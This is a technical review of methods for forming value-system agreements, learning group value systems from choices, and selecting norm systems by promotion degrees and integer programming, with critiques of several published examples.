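*Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, by Arturo Hernández-Sánchez and four co-authors, forms the groups and their value systems in one process:

1. Each person states a table of judgements, a list of value weights that add up to 1, and two limits on how far they will concede, one for the judgements and one for the weights.
2. The software links two people if both their tables and their weights are closer together than the smaller of their limits.
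3. In each round, everyone moves a little towards the people they have links to, and a little back towards their own original position.
4. The software then drops links between people who have drifted too far apart and adds links between people who have come close enough.
5. Once positions settle, people who are still connected, directly or through others, form a group with one shared value system.

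For person $i$'s table $X_i$, a round is

$$X_i(t+1) = X_i(t) + \varepsilon \sum_{j \in N_i(t)} \bigl(X_j(t) - X_i(t)\bigr) + \alpha(t)\,\nabla u_i\bigl(X_i(t)\bigr)$$

where $N_i(t)$ is the set of people linked to $i$ and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. The last term is the pull back to the person's own view. It shrinks over time, so that a group can settle on one point. The utility $u_i$ is zero when the group's table matches the person's own, and falls with the square of each difference:

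$$u_i(X) = -\sum_{v,a} \left(\frac{x_{va} - x_{i,va}}{1 - w_{i,v}}\right)^2$$

Here $x_{va}$ is the group's judgement of option $a$ by value $v$, and $w_{i,v}$ is the person's weight for that value. Weights go through the same process.

In the paper's example, four friends judge a private car and car sharing by power, tradition and safety, on a scale from 1 to 7. Suppose they all set a limit of 7 on the distance between their judgements and a loose limit on the distance between their weights. The second friend's judgements are 6.6 from the third's, and the third's are 4.7 from the fourth's, so these three form a group. The first friend's judgements are at least 8.1 from everyone else's, so the first friend stays alone. The three in the group rated the car's safety at 3, 3 and 1, and they settle on 2.5.

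That is slightly above their plain average of 2.33, because each person's influence is $1/(1-w)^2$ and the friend who rated the car at 1 cares less about safety than the second friend. Influence rises steeply with weight, from 4 for someone who gives a value half their weight to 10,000 for someone who gives it 0.99. A person could therefore take over a group's judgements on one value by exaggerating how much they care about it.

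### What the limits guarantee

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues define the problem as finding groups whose shared value system is within every member's limits. But the software compares linked people's current positions with each other and never compares the final agreement with anyone's starting point.

Suppose four people grade a value at 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, with equal pulls and a limit of 0.35. Each is linked to the next. If they move in small steps, they all settle on 0.45. The first and last have each moved by 0.45, more than either agreed to.

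The method resembles the Hegselmann–Krause model of opinion change, in which people repeatedly average their opinions with all opinions within a set distance limit of their own. Any two people in that model end up either in agreement or further apart than the limit, according to *On the Convergence of an Opinion-Action Coevolution Model with Bounded Confidence* (2026). But a person's final opinion can differ from their original one by much more than the limit. To enforce the limits people stated, the software could add a final check that lets anyone leave a group whose agreement is too far from their original view.

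The decentralised design is also supposed to protect privacy, since no central server holds everyone's data. However, each person starts by sending their original value system to their neighbours.

### The Dutch and European tests

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues applied the method to 876 participants in the Dutch energy consultation and to 36 European countries. They didn't have individual limits, so they gave everyone the same limits, based on how far apart pairs of participants were.

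| Share of pairs within the limit | Dutch groups | Average distance between members' judgements | European groups | Average distance between members' judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 45 | 0.29 | 11 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 8 | 0.84 | 2 | 0.52 |
| 75% | 3 | 1.86 | 1 | 0.84 |
| 100% | 1 | 2.47 | 1 | 0.84 |

The 45 Dutch groups consisted of one large group and many small ones, often with only one member. The paper's preferred version has eight groups, with a ranking of the energy policies for each. Becoming a major energy supplier ranks first in two groups and last in another, although it received the fewest points of any policy in the consultation. The table of rankings doesn't include group sizes, so a council couldn't tell from it whether a ranking represents hundreds of residents or one.

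The two European groups are a mostly Western one that ranks permissiveness first, and a mostly Eastern one, with Italy and Portugal, that ranks religiosity first. The paper adds that the religious group is more favourable to both divorce and adoption by gay couples. This is backwards, because the labels on the two groups' tables are the wrong way round. The table labelled as the religious group's has religiosity judging adoption at 0.11. Of the 17 countries that rank religiosity first in the published data for 34 countries, Portugal scores 0.11 and all the others are negative, so their average can't be 0.11. With the labels corrected, the judgements are:

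| Group | Religiosity on adoption | Religiosity on divorce | Permissiveness on adoption | Permissiveness on divorce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks religiosity first | −0.62 | −0.37 | −0.38 | 0.15 |
| Ranks permissiveness first | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.54 |

The pulls in the religious group are also so unequal that its result mostly follows one country, although the method is meant to avoid an unrepresentative average. Across those 17 countries, religiosity's plain average judgement of divorce is −0.16. The utility formula gives about −0.36, close to the published −0.37, because Georgia, with a weight of 0.94 for religiosity, has about half of the total pull.

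The paper reports much better utilities with several groups than with the single consensus of Lera-Leri and colleagues. In the Dutch test, the single consensus at $p=1$ left some residents with very low utility. At $p=\infty$, everyone's utility for the judgements was between −12.33 and −8, so nobody was close to a perfect 0. More people got close to 0 with several groups.

But this comparison uses the new method's own utility function, which the older method doesn't try to maximise. Adding groups also raises the score almost automatically. If a group splits in two, each half can keep the old agreement or find one that suits it better, so the best possible total can't fall. If every resident formed a group of one, everyone would score 0, the best possible score. A more informative test would compare the new method with an ordinary clustering algorithm that makes the same number of groups,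 or check whether each group's value system predicts choices that weren't used to form it.

### Learning several value systems from choices

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues start from people's choices instead of finished value systems. In their study of train travel, 388 people in Switzerland each chose between two routes nine times. The program learns one shared meaning for each value and a small number of value systems, each with its own weights, and assigns every traveller to one of them. It alternates between two steps:

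- assign each traveller to the value system that best predicts their choices;
- adjust the weights and the shared meanings to fit the travellers assigned to them, giving priority to the meanings.

It also makes occasional random changes, to avoid getting stuck on a poor solution.

Two measures determine how good a set of value systems is. Representativeness is the share of a person's choices that their group's value system predicts, averaged over everyone. Conciseness is the share of comparisons on which the two most similar value systems disagree. The program looks for a high value of

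$$\frac{\text{conciseness}}{1-\text{representativeness}}$$

so an extra group has to be clearly different from the others to be worthwhile. The result with three groups was:

| Main value and its weight | Travellers | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort, 0.92 | 262 | 86.5% |
| Time efficiency, 0.70 | 88 | 79.7% |
| Cost efficiency, 0.89 | 38 | 81.6% |

Business travellers made up 23% of the time group, compared with 9% of the whole sample, and people on shopping trips made up 16% of the cost group, compared with 8% of the whole sample. The program had no information about the purpose of the trips, so these differences are some evidence that the groups are real.

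Using several groups improved predictions only slightly. One value system predicted 80.7% of choices, two predicted 81.5% and three predicted 84.5%. Moving from one system to three adds about one correct prediction for every three travellers, and some of that gain is automatic because each traveller is assigned the system that fits best. Two groups had the best score on the ratio above, but the researchers chose three because two barely improved the predictions.

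The researchers, not the travellers, also chose the shared meanings. They decided that a faster route is more time-efficient, a cheaper one more cost-efficient, and one with fewer changes and more frequent trains more comfortable. The program reproduced these rules perfectly. In the 28% of cases where one route had fewer changes and the other had more frequent trains, the rules didn't determine which was more comfortable, so the program could rank them either way. This may be why the single value system put almost all its weight on comfort. A plain preference model with no values predicted 96.4% of choices, but its components matched the meanings of the values only about half the time or less. So either three simple values leave out much of what people care about, or the plain model memorised some of their choices.

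*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* extends the method to sequences of actions and trains a policy, a rule for how to act in each situation, for every group. It also asks for new comparisons as it learns. The test used simulated agents in the Firefighters setting and in a road grid where a car balances reaching its destination, safety and comfort. On comparisons kept back for testing, the results were:

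| Method | Firefighters: preferences predicted | Car: preferences predicted |
|---|---|---|
| The method from the train study | 91.5% | 77.1% |
| An earlier method that doesn't look for groups | 92.2% | 89.0% |
| The new method | 96.8% | 90.8% |

The new method found four or five groups in Firefighters, where the researchers had simulated five value systems. In the car setting, it found only four to six of 14 value systems, although each had a different best policy. It also got the meaning of comfort wrong in about a quarter of the car comparisons, so a weight for "comfort" partly measured something else.

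This approach works only if people share meanings. The method of Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues doesn't require this, so it could put the two mourners from the funeral in separate groups.

### One road, one speed limit

Separate agreements work well when people can have separate outcomes. A route planner can use the comfort group's weights for one traveller and the cost group's for another. But a town with eight value systems still has to choose one speed limit for each road. Averaging the groups' value systems would produce a single consensus again, so the groups have to agree on norms instead.

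The designer should first check whether the groups want different norms. In the simulations with sequences of actions, two groups with different preferences sometimes had the same best policy.

If they do differ, the groups could bargain. Suppose 70% of residents belong to a group that cares most about speed and 30% to one that cares most about safety, and each group scores three possible limits by its own value system:

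| Limit | Speed group | Safety group | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 40 km/h | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.42 |
| 30 km/h | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |

The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the groups' gains over what they would get without an agreement. Whoever sets that default can therefore decide the outcome. If the road stays closed until the groups agree, and both score a closed road at 0, the solution is 40 km/h. If the current limit of 50 km/h stays in force until they agree, the speed group would lose from any change, so the limit remains 50.

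*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that stretching or shifting one party's scale doesn't change the solution, so nobody has to know whether 0.7 means as much to one group as to the other. It also proves that two parties who weigh two issues differently can both gain by bargaining over each issue separately instead of splitting them as a bundle. A norm system covers many issues, so the safety group might accept a faster main road in return for a slower street outside the school.

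The theory also assumes that any mixture of two outcomes is available, as *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* points out. Three fixed speed limits don't meet this assumption, though different limits at different times of day might come close. Echenique and Núñez (2026) propose another procedure in *Compromise by "multimatum"*. Two parties take turns offering sets of options for the other to choose from. This leads to an efficient compromise, but it works only for two parties and requires a common scale for their preferences.

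The groups may also disagree about which procedure to use. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) examines this problem for bargaining between AI systems. The speed group would do better with a vote, which it would win because 70% favor 50 km/h. Voting assumes that the majority should decide, however much the minority stands to lose. Giving one vote to each group rather than each person would be worse in a case like the 45 Dutch groups, where a few individuals could outvote the large group.

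An advantage of voting on norms one at a time is that if each group votes for a sound norm system, the norms that win a strict majority also form a sound system. Two conflicting norms can't both win, because at least one group would have had to vote for both. But if three groups of equal size each want a different way to slow traffic, none gets a majority and the town does nothing, even though everyone wanted traffic slowed.

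The last option is to set separate policies for areas where a large majority belongs to one group, as Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest. This assumes that people with similar values live near each other and that each rule mainly affects the area's residents, which isn't true of rules for a road that commuters use. The majority may also change. In *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) point out that a good fit between norms and members' values doesn't last, because people come and go and their values change.

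Local rules can also conflict where they overlap. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (2024) lists three common ways to resolve such conflicts: follow the most specific norm, the most recent one, or the one from the highest authority. A speed limit for a school street would override a limit for the whole town because it is more specific. If two districts set different limits for the road along their shared border, the rules may be equally specific and have equal authority. The newer limit would then apply because it is newer, regardless of either district's values.

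## Scoring how far a norm promotes a value

Choosing norms by a weighted sum requires a promotion degree for each pair of candidate norm and value, which is a number from −1 to 1 for how far the norm promotes the value. The degree is 0 if the norm has no bearing on the value. The decision maker can state the degree directly, derive it from judgements of the action the norm regulates, or measure it by how the society fares under the norm.

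### Stating the degree

In their 2018 paper, Serramia and colleagues ask the decision maker for the degrees. In their airport border example, free passage gets 1 for free movement and −1 for safety. The other four candidates all get −1 for free movement and 1 for safety, whether they make every passenger register a passport or only make visitors fill in a form. So a form for visitors counts as much for safety as a form for everybody, and as much against free movement as registering every passport. These equal scores seem wrong, but the method has no way to show whether they are.

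Sierra, Osman and colleagues object in *Value alignment* (2021, first presented in 2019) that this approach assumes how much a norm supports a value instead of modelling it. Serramia and colleagues later conceded that these degrees of support are hard to find and can bias the selection of norms. Still, a decision maker who states a degree can take into account anything they know, including that nobody will obey the norm.

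### Deriving the degree from judgements of the action

In 2023, Serramia and colleagues tied the degree to the two judgement functions, $\alpha^+_v(a)$ for doing an action and $\alpha^-_v(a)$ for not doing it. The degree may depend only on these two numbers and on whether the norm obliges, permits or prohibits the action. It must also meet four conditions:

- Coherence: obliging and permitting the same action can't have degrees of opposite sign, and prohibiting it can't have the same sign as either.
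- Neutrality: if doing the action and not doing it are both neutral, any norm about it scores 0.
- Pursuit of the praiseworthy: if doing the action is good, obliging or permitting it can't harm the value, and prohibiting it can't promote the value.
- Avoidance of the blameworthy: if doing the action is bad, obliging or permitting it can't promote the value, and prohibiting it can't harm the value. Obliging it must also be at least as harmful as permitting it.

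Many formulas would meet these conditions. Serramia and colleagues propose a linear one:

$$
\text{degree} =
\begin{cases}
\dfrac{\alpha^+_v(a) - \alpha^-_v(a)}{2} & \text{if the norm obliges } a \\[2ex]
\lambda \cdot \dfrac{\alpha^+_v(a) - \alpha^-_v(a)}{2} & \text{if it permits } a \\[2ex]
-\dfrac{\alpha^+_v(a) - \alpha^-_v(a)}{2} & \text{if it prohibits } a
\end{cases}
$$

The decision maker chooses $\lambda$, a fraction between 0 and 1. An obligation gets the full score of 1 only if doing the action is as good as possible and not doing it is as bad as possible.

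The formula relies on the rule that the same value can't make both doing an action and not doing it good. Without that rule, an action could have judgements of 0.2 for doing it and 0.8 for not doing it. An obligation to do it would then score −0.3, even though doing it is good.

The litter game, which the literature calls the public civility game, shows the formula at work. With the judgements given earlier and $\lambda = 1$, the degrees are:

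| Norm | Civility | Timeliness |
|---|---|---|
| Oblige agents to bin litter in their way | (0.8 − 0)/2 = 0.4 | (−0.5 − 0.5)/2 = −0.5 |
| Oblige agents to bin all visible litter | (1 − 0)/2 = 0.5 | (−1 − 1)/2 = −1 |
| Permit agents to kick litter aside | (−1 − 1)/2 = −1 | (1 + 1)/2 = 1 |

The duties score low on civility because walking past someone else's litter isn't wrong. If walking past were as bad as binning the litter is good, the narrower duty would score 0.8 instead of 0.4.

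The formula makes no other distinction between a duty and a supererogatory act. An ordinary duty with judgements of 0.4 for doing it and −0.4 for skipping it would also get 0.4. In the ethics literature that Serramia and colleagues draw on, obligation suits actions that are both good to do and bad to skip, while being good to do is enough for permission. By that standard, agents should be free to leave other people's litter alone. But the formula never scores permission above obligation for a good action. The four conditions don't require this, so a formula that scored permission higher for supererogatory acts could also satisfy them.

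### Measuring the degree by what follows

Sierra and colleagues start from states of the world instead of actions. For them, a value is a preference over states: for any two states, it gives a number from −1 to 1 for how much better the second is than the first. A norm changes which states follow from which actions. With a 20% income tax, for example, payday leads to a state in which a worker has gained only 80% of the salary. A norm is aligned with a value if it moves the society to states that the value prefers. The degree of alignment is the average preference over all the steps in all the paths the society could take:

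$$\text{alignment} = \frac{\sum_{p} \sum_{(s,s') \in p} \text{Pref}_v(s, s')}{\sum_{p} \text{length}(p)}$$

Here $p$ is a path, a sequence of steps that each go from a state $s$ to the next state $s'$. There are usually too many paths to list, so a program takes a random sample.

Their example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players get 6 each if both cooperate and 3 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 9 and the other gets nothing. The candidates are no tax, a flat tax of a third, and a rising tax that takes nothing from winnings of 3, 3 from winnings of 6 and 5 from winnings of 9. One reading of equality measures inequality as the gap between the players' totals divided by the larger total, and prefers states where this is lower. Suppose one player always cooperates and the other defects in five of ten rounds:

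| Tax | Final totals | Inequality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 and 75 | 0.60 |
| Flat | 20 and 50 | 0.60 |
| Rising | 15 and 35 | 0.57 |

The rising tax is best aligned with equality, as Sierra and colleagues also found in simulations where the second player chose at random. The flat tax makes no difference to equality because it shrinks both totals in the same proportion. A player who cares only about personal gain would rank no tax first.

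Montes and Sierra (2021), in *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems*, stopped averaging over steps and scored only the state at the end. Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, define alignment as the expected score of that final state:

$$\text{alignment} = \mathbb{E}\left[f_v(\text{final state})\right]$$

where $f_v$ rates any state from −1 to 1. This is a smaller change than it looks. If the preference between two states is just the difference in their scores, as in the table above, the steps along a path add up to the last score minus the first, and everything in between cancels out. With the same starting state and number of steps, both versions then rank norms identically. Neither would register a famine from which the society had recovered by the end. To count it, a designer would have to score every state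 along the way, which Montes and Sierra mention as an alternative.

A society's final score on a value partly reflects conditions that its norms didn't bring about. In a simulated society of 200 taxpayers, equality scores 0.34 with no norms in force and 0.95 under the best norms found, so the norms account for 0.61 of the 0.95. Comparing the score under each norm system with the score under no norms avoids crediting the norms with those other conditions.

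These measurements all depend on how likely each path is. Sierra and colleagues treat every step as equally likely, which they admit is unrealistic. Barez and Torr (2023), in *Measuring Value Alignment*, restate the method for AI systems and make a similar assumption. In their example, a car that always drives slowly scores 0 for safety, and a car that drives fast when it is safe scores about −0.22. They give the slow car only a 90% chance of staying safe at each step, but its score of 0 is calculated as if it always stays safe. The fast car has an accident only if it keeps driving fast after conditions become unsafe, which its norm doesn't require.

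### Norms that people break, and side effects

Montes and Sierra describe the earlier work of Serramia and colleagues as implicitly deontological, because it doesn't assess norms by their outcomes. Serramia and colleagues call their 2023 approach inherently utilitarian. Both descriptions are partly right, because the degrees come from judgements of actions, but the norms are then selected by maximising a sum.

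The practical difference shows when people ignore a norm. Suppose a share $q_0$ of agents do an action before the norm and a share $q_1$ do it afterwards. The average judgement of their conduct then changes by

$$(q_1 - q_0)\left(\alpha^+_v(a) - \alpha^-_v(a)\right)$$

The linear formula gives exactly this result if half the agents did the action beforehand, an obligation brings in all the rest, and a prohibition stops everyone. Real norms rarely meet these conditions. Suppose the duty to bin all visible litter is so demanding that it raises the share who comply only from 5% to 15%, while the narrower duty raises it from 10% to 70%. The broader duty then improves civility by 0.1 × 1 = 0.10 and the narrower one by 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. Their promotion degrees, 0.5 for the broader duty and 0.4 for the narrower one, rank them in the opposite order.

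Agents can also obey a norm without promoting the value it is meant to serve. *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, a 2026 paper on technical governance, treats compliance with a norm and promotion of a value as separate questions, and warns that norms may fail to promote the values behind regulation. For example, agents who must bin all the litter they see might take routes where they won't see any, leaving the dirtiest streets as they were. The duty would still have a degree of 0.5 for civility, but measuring the litter left on the streets would reveal the problem.

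Measuring outcomes reveals a side effect only if the measure covers it. In Montes and Sierra's society, 10 of the 200 taxpayers always try to evade tax. Fairness depends on how many of these evaders end up in the poorest fifth, regardless of how rich the others become. Under the norms that were best for equality, most evaders ended up among the richest people, and fairness scored −0.28. With no norms at all, fairness scored −0.59, so by this measure the norms made the society fairer.

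### The fraction for permissions

Serramia and colleagues let the decision maker choose $\lambda$, noting that a value close to 1 favours permissions and a value close to 0 favours obligations. They use 1 in the litter game because they don't want to favour obligations. But $\lambda$ also has a factual meaning in the calculation with shares of agents, where it is the share of agents not yet doing the action who would start if permitted. A value of 1 therefore means that every agent permitted to kick litter will kick it.

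The choice of $\lambda$ does not affect whether permitting or prohibiting an action scores higher, because the two degrees have opposite signs for any $\lambda$ above 0. It matters when comparing a permission with an obligation to do something else. Suppose a library wants quiet and can either permit visitors to take calls in the lobby or oblige them to hand in their phones at the door. If taking calls in the lobby has judgements of 0.9 for doing it and −0.5 for not doing it, permitting it scores 0.7$\lambda$. If handing in a phone has judgements of 0.8 and 0, obliging it scores 0.4. The permission therefore scores higher if $\lambda$ is above about 0.57. People take up some permissions eagerly and ignore others, so estimating a separate fraction for each permission would make more sense than using one for all of them.

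### False precision

Few people could say why binning litter should score 0.8 for civility instead of 0.7. If each civility judgement in the litter game could be off by 0.2, the narrower duty's degree could be from 0.3 to 0.6 and the broader duty's from 0.4 to 0.6. These ranges overlap, so the numbers wouldn't show which duty does more for civility.

Survey data doesn't always settle whether a norm promotes or harms a value. Serramia and colleagues took judgements for Sweden, Albania and the Czech Republic from the European Values Study, in which the 374 religious Czechs rated divorce 0.01 on average. Permitting divorce therefore promotes religiosity by 0.01 and prohibiting it harms religiosity by 0.01, but a slightly different sample could have reversed both signs. Like Lera-Leri and colleagues, they scored *not* divorcing as the negative of divorcing, and they note that using 0 instead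 would change little in this case. It would halve every degree, which keeps the norms in the same order as long as the designer treats every action the same way.

Formulas for states can be just as misleading. One of Sierra and colleagues' readings of equality is meant to favour personal gain only if equality doesn't fall. But if both players have 10 and one gains 9 while the other gains nothing, the formula gives the winner a preference of 0.24 for the new, less equal state. It rewards getting ahead of the other player, which is nearly the opposite of equality. Osman and d'Inverno (2023), in *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, observe that research on aligning norms with values had lacked a foundational computational model of values. A designer can at least test a formula on a few simple cases to see whether the results match its description.

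### Norms that depend on one another

A promotion degree applies to a single norm, but a norm's effect can depend on which others are in force. Montes and Sierra's society has four norms, which set the tax rates, how the money is redistributed, the chance of catching evaders and the fine. A fine has no effect if the authorities never catch anyone, nor does redistribution if nobody pays tax. Scored without the others in force, each of these two norms would get 0, and a designer might drop both.

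Norms can also interfere with one another. Montes and Sierra took the best system for each aim and tested the effect of adding each of its norms to every subset of the others. Adding a norm never lowered the score in the system that was best for equality, but it sometimes did in the systems that were best for fairness and for both values together.

Requiring a sound norm system doesn't solve this, because these four norms neither conflict nor overlap. A designer who states or derives the degrees could also check each pair of candidates to see whether either norm would work differently without the other. Twenty candidates make 190 pairs, but a knowledgeable person could dismiss most of them at a glance. Checking pairs would still miss norms that work only in groups of three.

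## Selecting the best set of norms with numerical weights

Once every candidate norm has a promotion degree for every value, a designer can select the best norm system in four steps:

1. Mark which candidates can't go together.
2. Turn the ranking of values into weights.
3. Calculate each norm's score from its promotion degrees and the weights.
4. Find the sound norm system with the highest total score.

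A computer can do the last two steps, but the first two depend on the designer's judgement. Small choices in those steps can change which norms are selected.

### Marking which norms can go together

The airport border example from 2018 has five candidates:

1. All passengers may cross freely.
2. All passengers must register their passports.
3. All passengers must fill in a form.
4. Locals must fill in a form.
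5. Visitors must fill in a form.

Serramia and colleagues use three relations between norms, which they take from Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues: two norms can conflict, one can substitute for the other, or one can generalise the other. Each norm $i$ has a variable $x_i$, which is 1 if the norm is selected and 0 if it isn't. The relations then become constraints on these variables:

| Relation | Example | Constraint |
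|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Free passage and passport registration | $x_1 + x_2 \le 1$ |
| Substitution | Passport registration and a form for everyone | $x_2 + x_3 \le 1$ |
| Generalisation | A form for everyone and a form for visitors | $x_3 + x_5 \le 1$ |
| All the narrower norms under a general one | A form for locals and a form for visitors | $x_4 + x_5 \le 1$ |

The last constraint stops the program from enacting a norm for everyone as two narrower norms that together cover everyone. But if a general norm has only one narrower norm under it, the constraint also stops the program from ever selecting that narrower norm. In the litter game, this would rule out the duty to bin litter in one's way, which is the best norm in that game.

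In 2023, Serramia and colleagues dropped this constraint, which creates the opposite problem. Suppose a society gives safety a weight of 2 and free movement a weight of 1, and each norm requiring a form fully promotes safety and fully harms free movement. A single norm requiring the form from everyone then scores 1, while two narrower norms that together cover everyone score 2 in total, although they require the same thing. A better constraint would apply only when the narrower norms together cover everything that the general one covers.

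Relations are also easy to miss. Free passage means crossing without doing anything else, so it should conflict with a form for locals, but the example omits that conflict.

### Turning a ranking into weights

The 2018 rule gives each value a random increment between 0 and 1, plus the weights of the values immediately below it. The 2023 rule gives each value 1 plus the weights of all the ranks below it. For three values in strict order, with the random increments set to 1, the weights are:

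| Value | 2018 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 4 |
| Second | 2 | 2 |
| Third | 1 | 1 |

Suppose one norm fully serves the first value and another fully serves the other two. They tie at 3 under the 2018 rule, but the first norm wins by 4 to 3 under the 2023 rule. With random increments, the 2018 result depends on whether the first value's increment is larger than the third's, so each norm is equally likely to win.

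The gap between the rules widens as the list of values gets longer. If a society ranked Schwartz's ten values with no ties, the top value would have 18% of the total weight under the 2018 rule and 50% under the 2023 rule.

The 2018 rule also has trouble with values that aren't in strict order. If two values are equally important, it puts one above the other at random, which makes one count twice as much as the other when the increments are 1. If the authority leaves two values unranked, the weight of a third can change. The top value in a strict order of four has a weight of 4, but if the middle two are unranked, its weight rises to 5 because the bottom value is counted twice, once through each middle value.

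A larger version of the litter game shows how much the weights can matter. Serramia Amoros (2021), in *Value-aligned norm selection*, lets agents throw litter aside, throw it aside after checking that this is safe, or bin it. This doctoral thesis uses a promotion formula that favours permissions over obligations for supererogatory acts. With weights of 2 and 1 for the higher and lower value, or equal weights for a tie, the best norms are:

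| Priority | Norms selected |
|---|---|
| Civility first | Prohibit throwing litter aside; permit binning it |
| Equal | Permit throwing litter aside after a safety check |
| Timeliness first | Oblige agents to throw litter aside |

The last result shows the need to check the candidate norms first, since few people would want one that obliges agents to throw litter where it might hit someone.

Ranking civility first doesn't guarantee the prohibition in the first row. If timeliness has a weight of 1, civility needs a weight above about 1.76. Below that, including when the two values are weighted equally, the permission to throw litter after a safety check wins. With the same ranking and promotion degrees, the 2018 rule would select the prohibition about 62% of the time and the permission about 38% if it drew its increments uniformly at random between 0 and 1.

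### The integer program

Selecting the norms is an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise} \quad & \sum_i x_i s_i \\
\text{subject to} \quad & x_i + x_j \le 1 \quad \text{for each pair that can't go together} \\
& \sum_i x_i c_i \le b \\
& x_i \in \{0, 1\}
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $s_i$ is the norm's score, $c_i$ is its cost and $b$ is the budget. The 2023 version has no budget. For the original litter game, the program maximises $0.3x_1 + 0x_2 - x_3$, where $x_1$ stands for binning litter in one's way, $x_2$ for binning all visible litter and $x_3$ for permission to kick litter aside. No two of these norms can be selected together, so the program selects the first.

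The 2018 objective also included the criteria that Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues had used, low cost and broad coverage. The designer divides a total weight of 1 among values, cost and coverage. But the cost formula gives a score of 0 to enacting no norms and the maximum score to enacting a norm that costs nothing. A free norm that slightly harms the society's values can therefore score higher overall than having no norms.

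The selection problem is NP-hard, so a method that solved every case quickly could also be used to solve many other problems for which no fast method is known. One of these is to take a set of dots, with lines joining some of them, and find the largest group in which no two dots are joined. This becomes a norm selection problem if each dot is a norm, each line is a conflict between two norms, and every norm has the same positive score. The best norm system is then the largest group of unjoined dots.

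### Reworking the airport example

At the airport, free passage serves free movement at the expense of safety, and the other four norms do the reverse. With weights of 2 for free movement and 1 for safety, the scores are:

| Norm system | Counting only promotion | Counting promotion and harm |
|---|---|---|
| No norms | 0 | 0 |
| Free passage | 2 | 1 |
| Free passage and a form for locals or visitors | 3 | 0 |
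| A form for everyone | 1 | −1 |
| Passport registration and a form for locals or visitors | 2 | −2 |

The 2018 paper's two answers, free passage with a form for locals or for visitors, are therefore best only if harms don't count. If harms are included, adding either form loses exactly as much as free passage gains, whatever the random increments are.

Taken literally, the published formula gives a third answer. It divides the value score by the sum of all the candidates' scores, to put it on the same scale as cost and coverage. Here that sum is 1 − 4 = −3, and dividing by a negative number reverses the order of the scores. If the budget allows, a solver would then choose passport registration with a form for locals or visitors, which is the worst system in the table. Dividing by the sum of the scores' absolute values, which is 5, would fix this.

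### What adding up scores rewards

Without a budget, the program selects every compatible norm that scores even slightly above zero. It doesn't count the burden of having many rules unless the designer includes that burden in the scores.

Many weak norms can also outscore a strong one. If three values have weights of 4, 2 and 1, a norm that fully promotes the first value scores 4, while nine norms that each promote the second by 0.25 score 4.5 in total. If the strong norm conflicts with the nine weak ones, the program drops it.

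Serramia and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that their approach shares the problems of utilitarianism, including that it may be impossible to quantify how good a norm is for a value. They add that if norms emerge from the agents' own behaviour, the method can only measure how well those norms fit the values.

### How long the computation takes

In 2018, Serramia and colleagues timed a commercial solver on 27,000 generated problems with about 500, 1,000 or 5,000 norms. These problems included cost and coverage but not values. The hardest ones had many conflicts and few generalisations, and took about 1.6, 7 and 280 seconds for the three sizes. Generalisations help because selecting a general norm rules out all the norms below it. However, the problems with fewer generalisations also had more conflicts, so the experiment can't fully separate the two effects. Budget size made little difference.

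They then added values to the hardest kind of problem, which had no generalisations. The table gives some of the median times in seconds:

| Problem | 500 norms | 1,000 norms | 5,000 norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No values | 1.67 | 6.28 | 199.39 |
| Norms linked to values at random | 1.67 | 6.82 | 227.27 |
| 80% of norms support the least important values | 1.67 | 6.37 | 190.91 |
| Number of values per norm varies widely | 1.59 | 6.14 | 204.97 |

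Including values increased the solver's median time by at most 14%. It sometimes reduced the time, because clear differences between norms help the solver discard the weaker ones. But every norm fully promoted the values it was linked to, so these runs didn't include norms that harm values.

Serramia Amoros included such norms in later tests. Most of the 10,000 problems with 500 norms took less than a second to solve, but some took more than ten seconds. In the hardest problems, about a tenth of all pairs of norms were related, mostly by conflicts. In another test, a quarter of the pairs were related, and half of those relations were conflicts. Solving time in that test grew exponentially with the number of norms, and problems with more than 3,000 norms exceeded the one-hour limit. So the earlier result of under five minutes for 5,000 norms doesn't apply to every problem of that size.

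For most uses, the main limit is likely to be people's time rather than computing time, because someone has to decide which pairs of norms conflict or overlap. Serramia and colleagues suggest using the method for Parlement et Citoyens, a French website where 11 consultations had produced 1,411 proposed articles of law. A solver could probably handle that many, but they form almost a million pairs. Even a single consultation of average size would have about 8,000 pairs. In 2018, they left finding these conflicts and overlaps automatically to future work.

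### Sweden, Albania and the Czech Republic

The 2023 paper applies the method to three countries in the European Values Study. The candidate norms permit or prohibit divorce, and permit or prohibit adoption by gay couples. As in the study of 34 countries, the judgements under religiosity and permissiveness are the average opinions of religious and non-religious respondents. The weights are the two groups' shares of the respondents.

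| Country | Religious share | Score for permitting adoption | Score for permitting divorce | Norms selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 31% | 0.56 | 0.70 | Permit both |
| Albania | 72% | −0.62 | −0.29 | Prohibit both |
| Czech Republic | 22% | 0.07 | 0.25 | Permit both |

Religious Swedes rated divorce at 0.56 on average and other Swedes rated it at 0.76. The score for permitting divorce is therefore

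$$0.31 \times 0.56 + 0.69 \times 0.76 = 0.70$$

This is just the average opinion of all the respondents. Multiplying each group's average by its share of the population and adding the results always gives the overall average. Dividing Swedes into left-handed and right-handed people would also have given 0.70. The case therefore doesn't test whether values add anything to an opinion poll, because the method would choose the same norms without the values.

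It doesn't test the weights either. Both actions score positively on both values in Sweden and negatively on both in Albania, so any positive weights give the same answers there. The two values give opposite signs only for adoption in the Czech Republic, which scores −0.09 on religiosity and 0.12 on permissiveness. Permitting adoption wins there whenever permissiveness has the larger weight, and most Czech respondents put permissiveness first.

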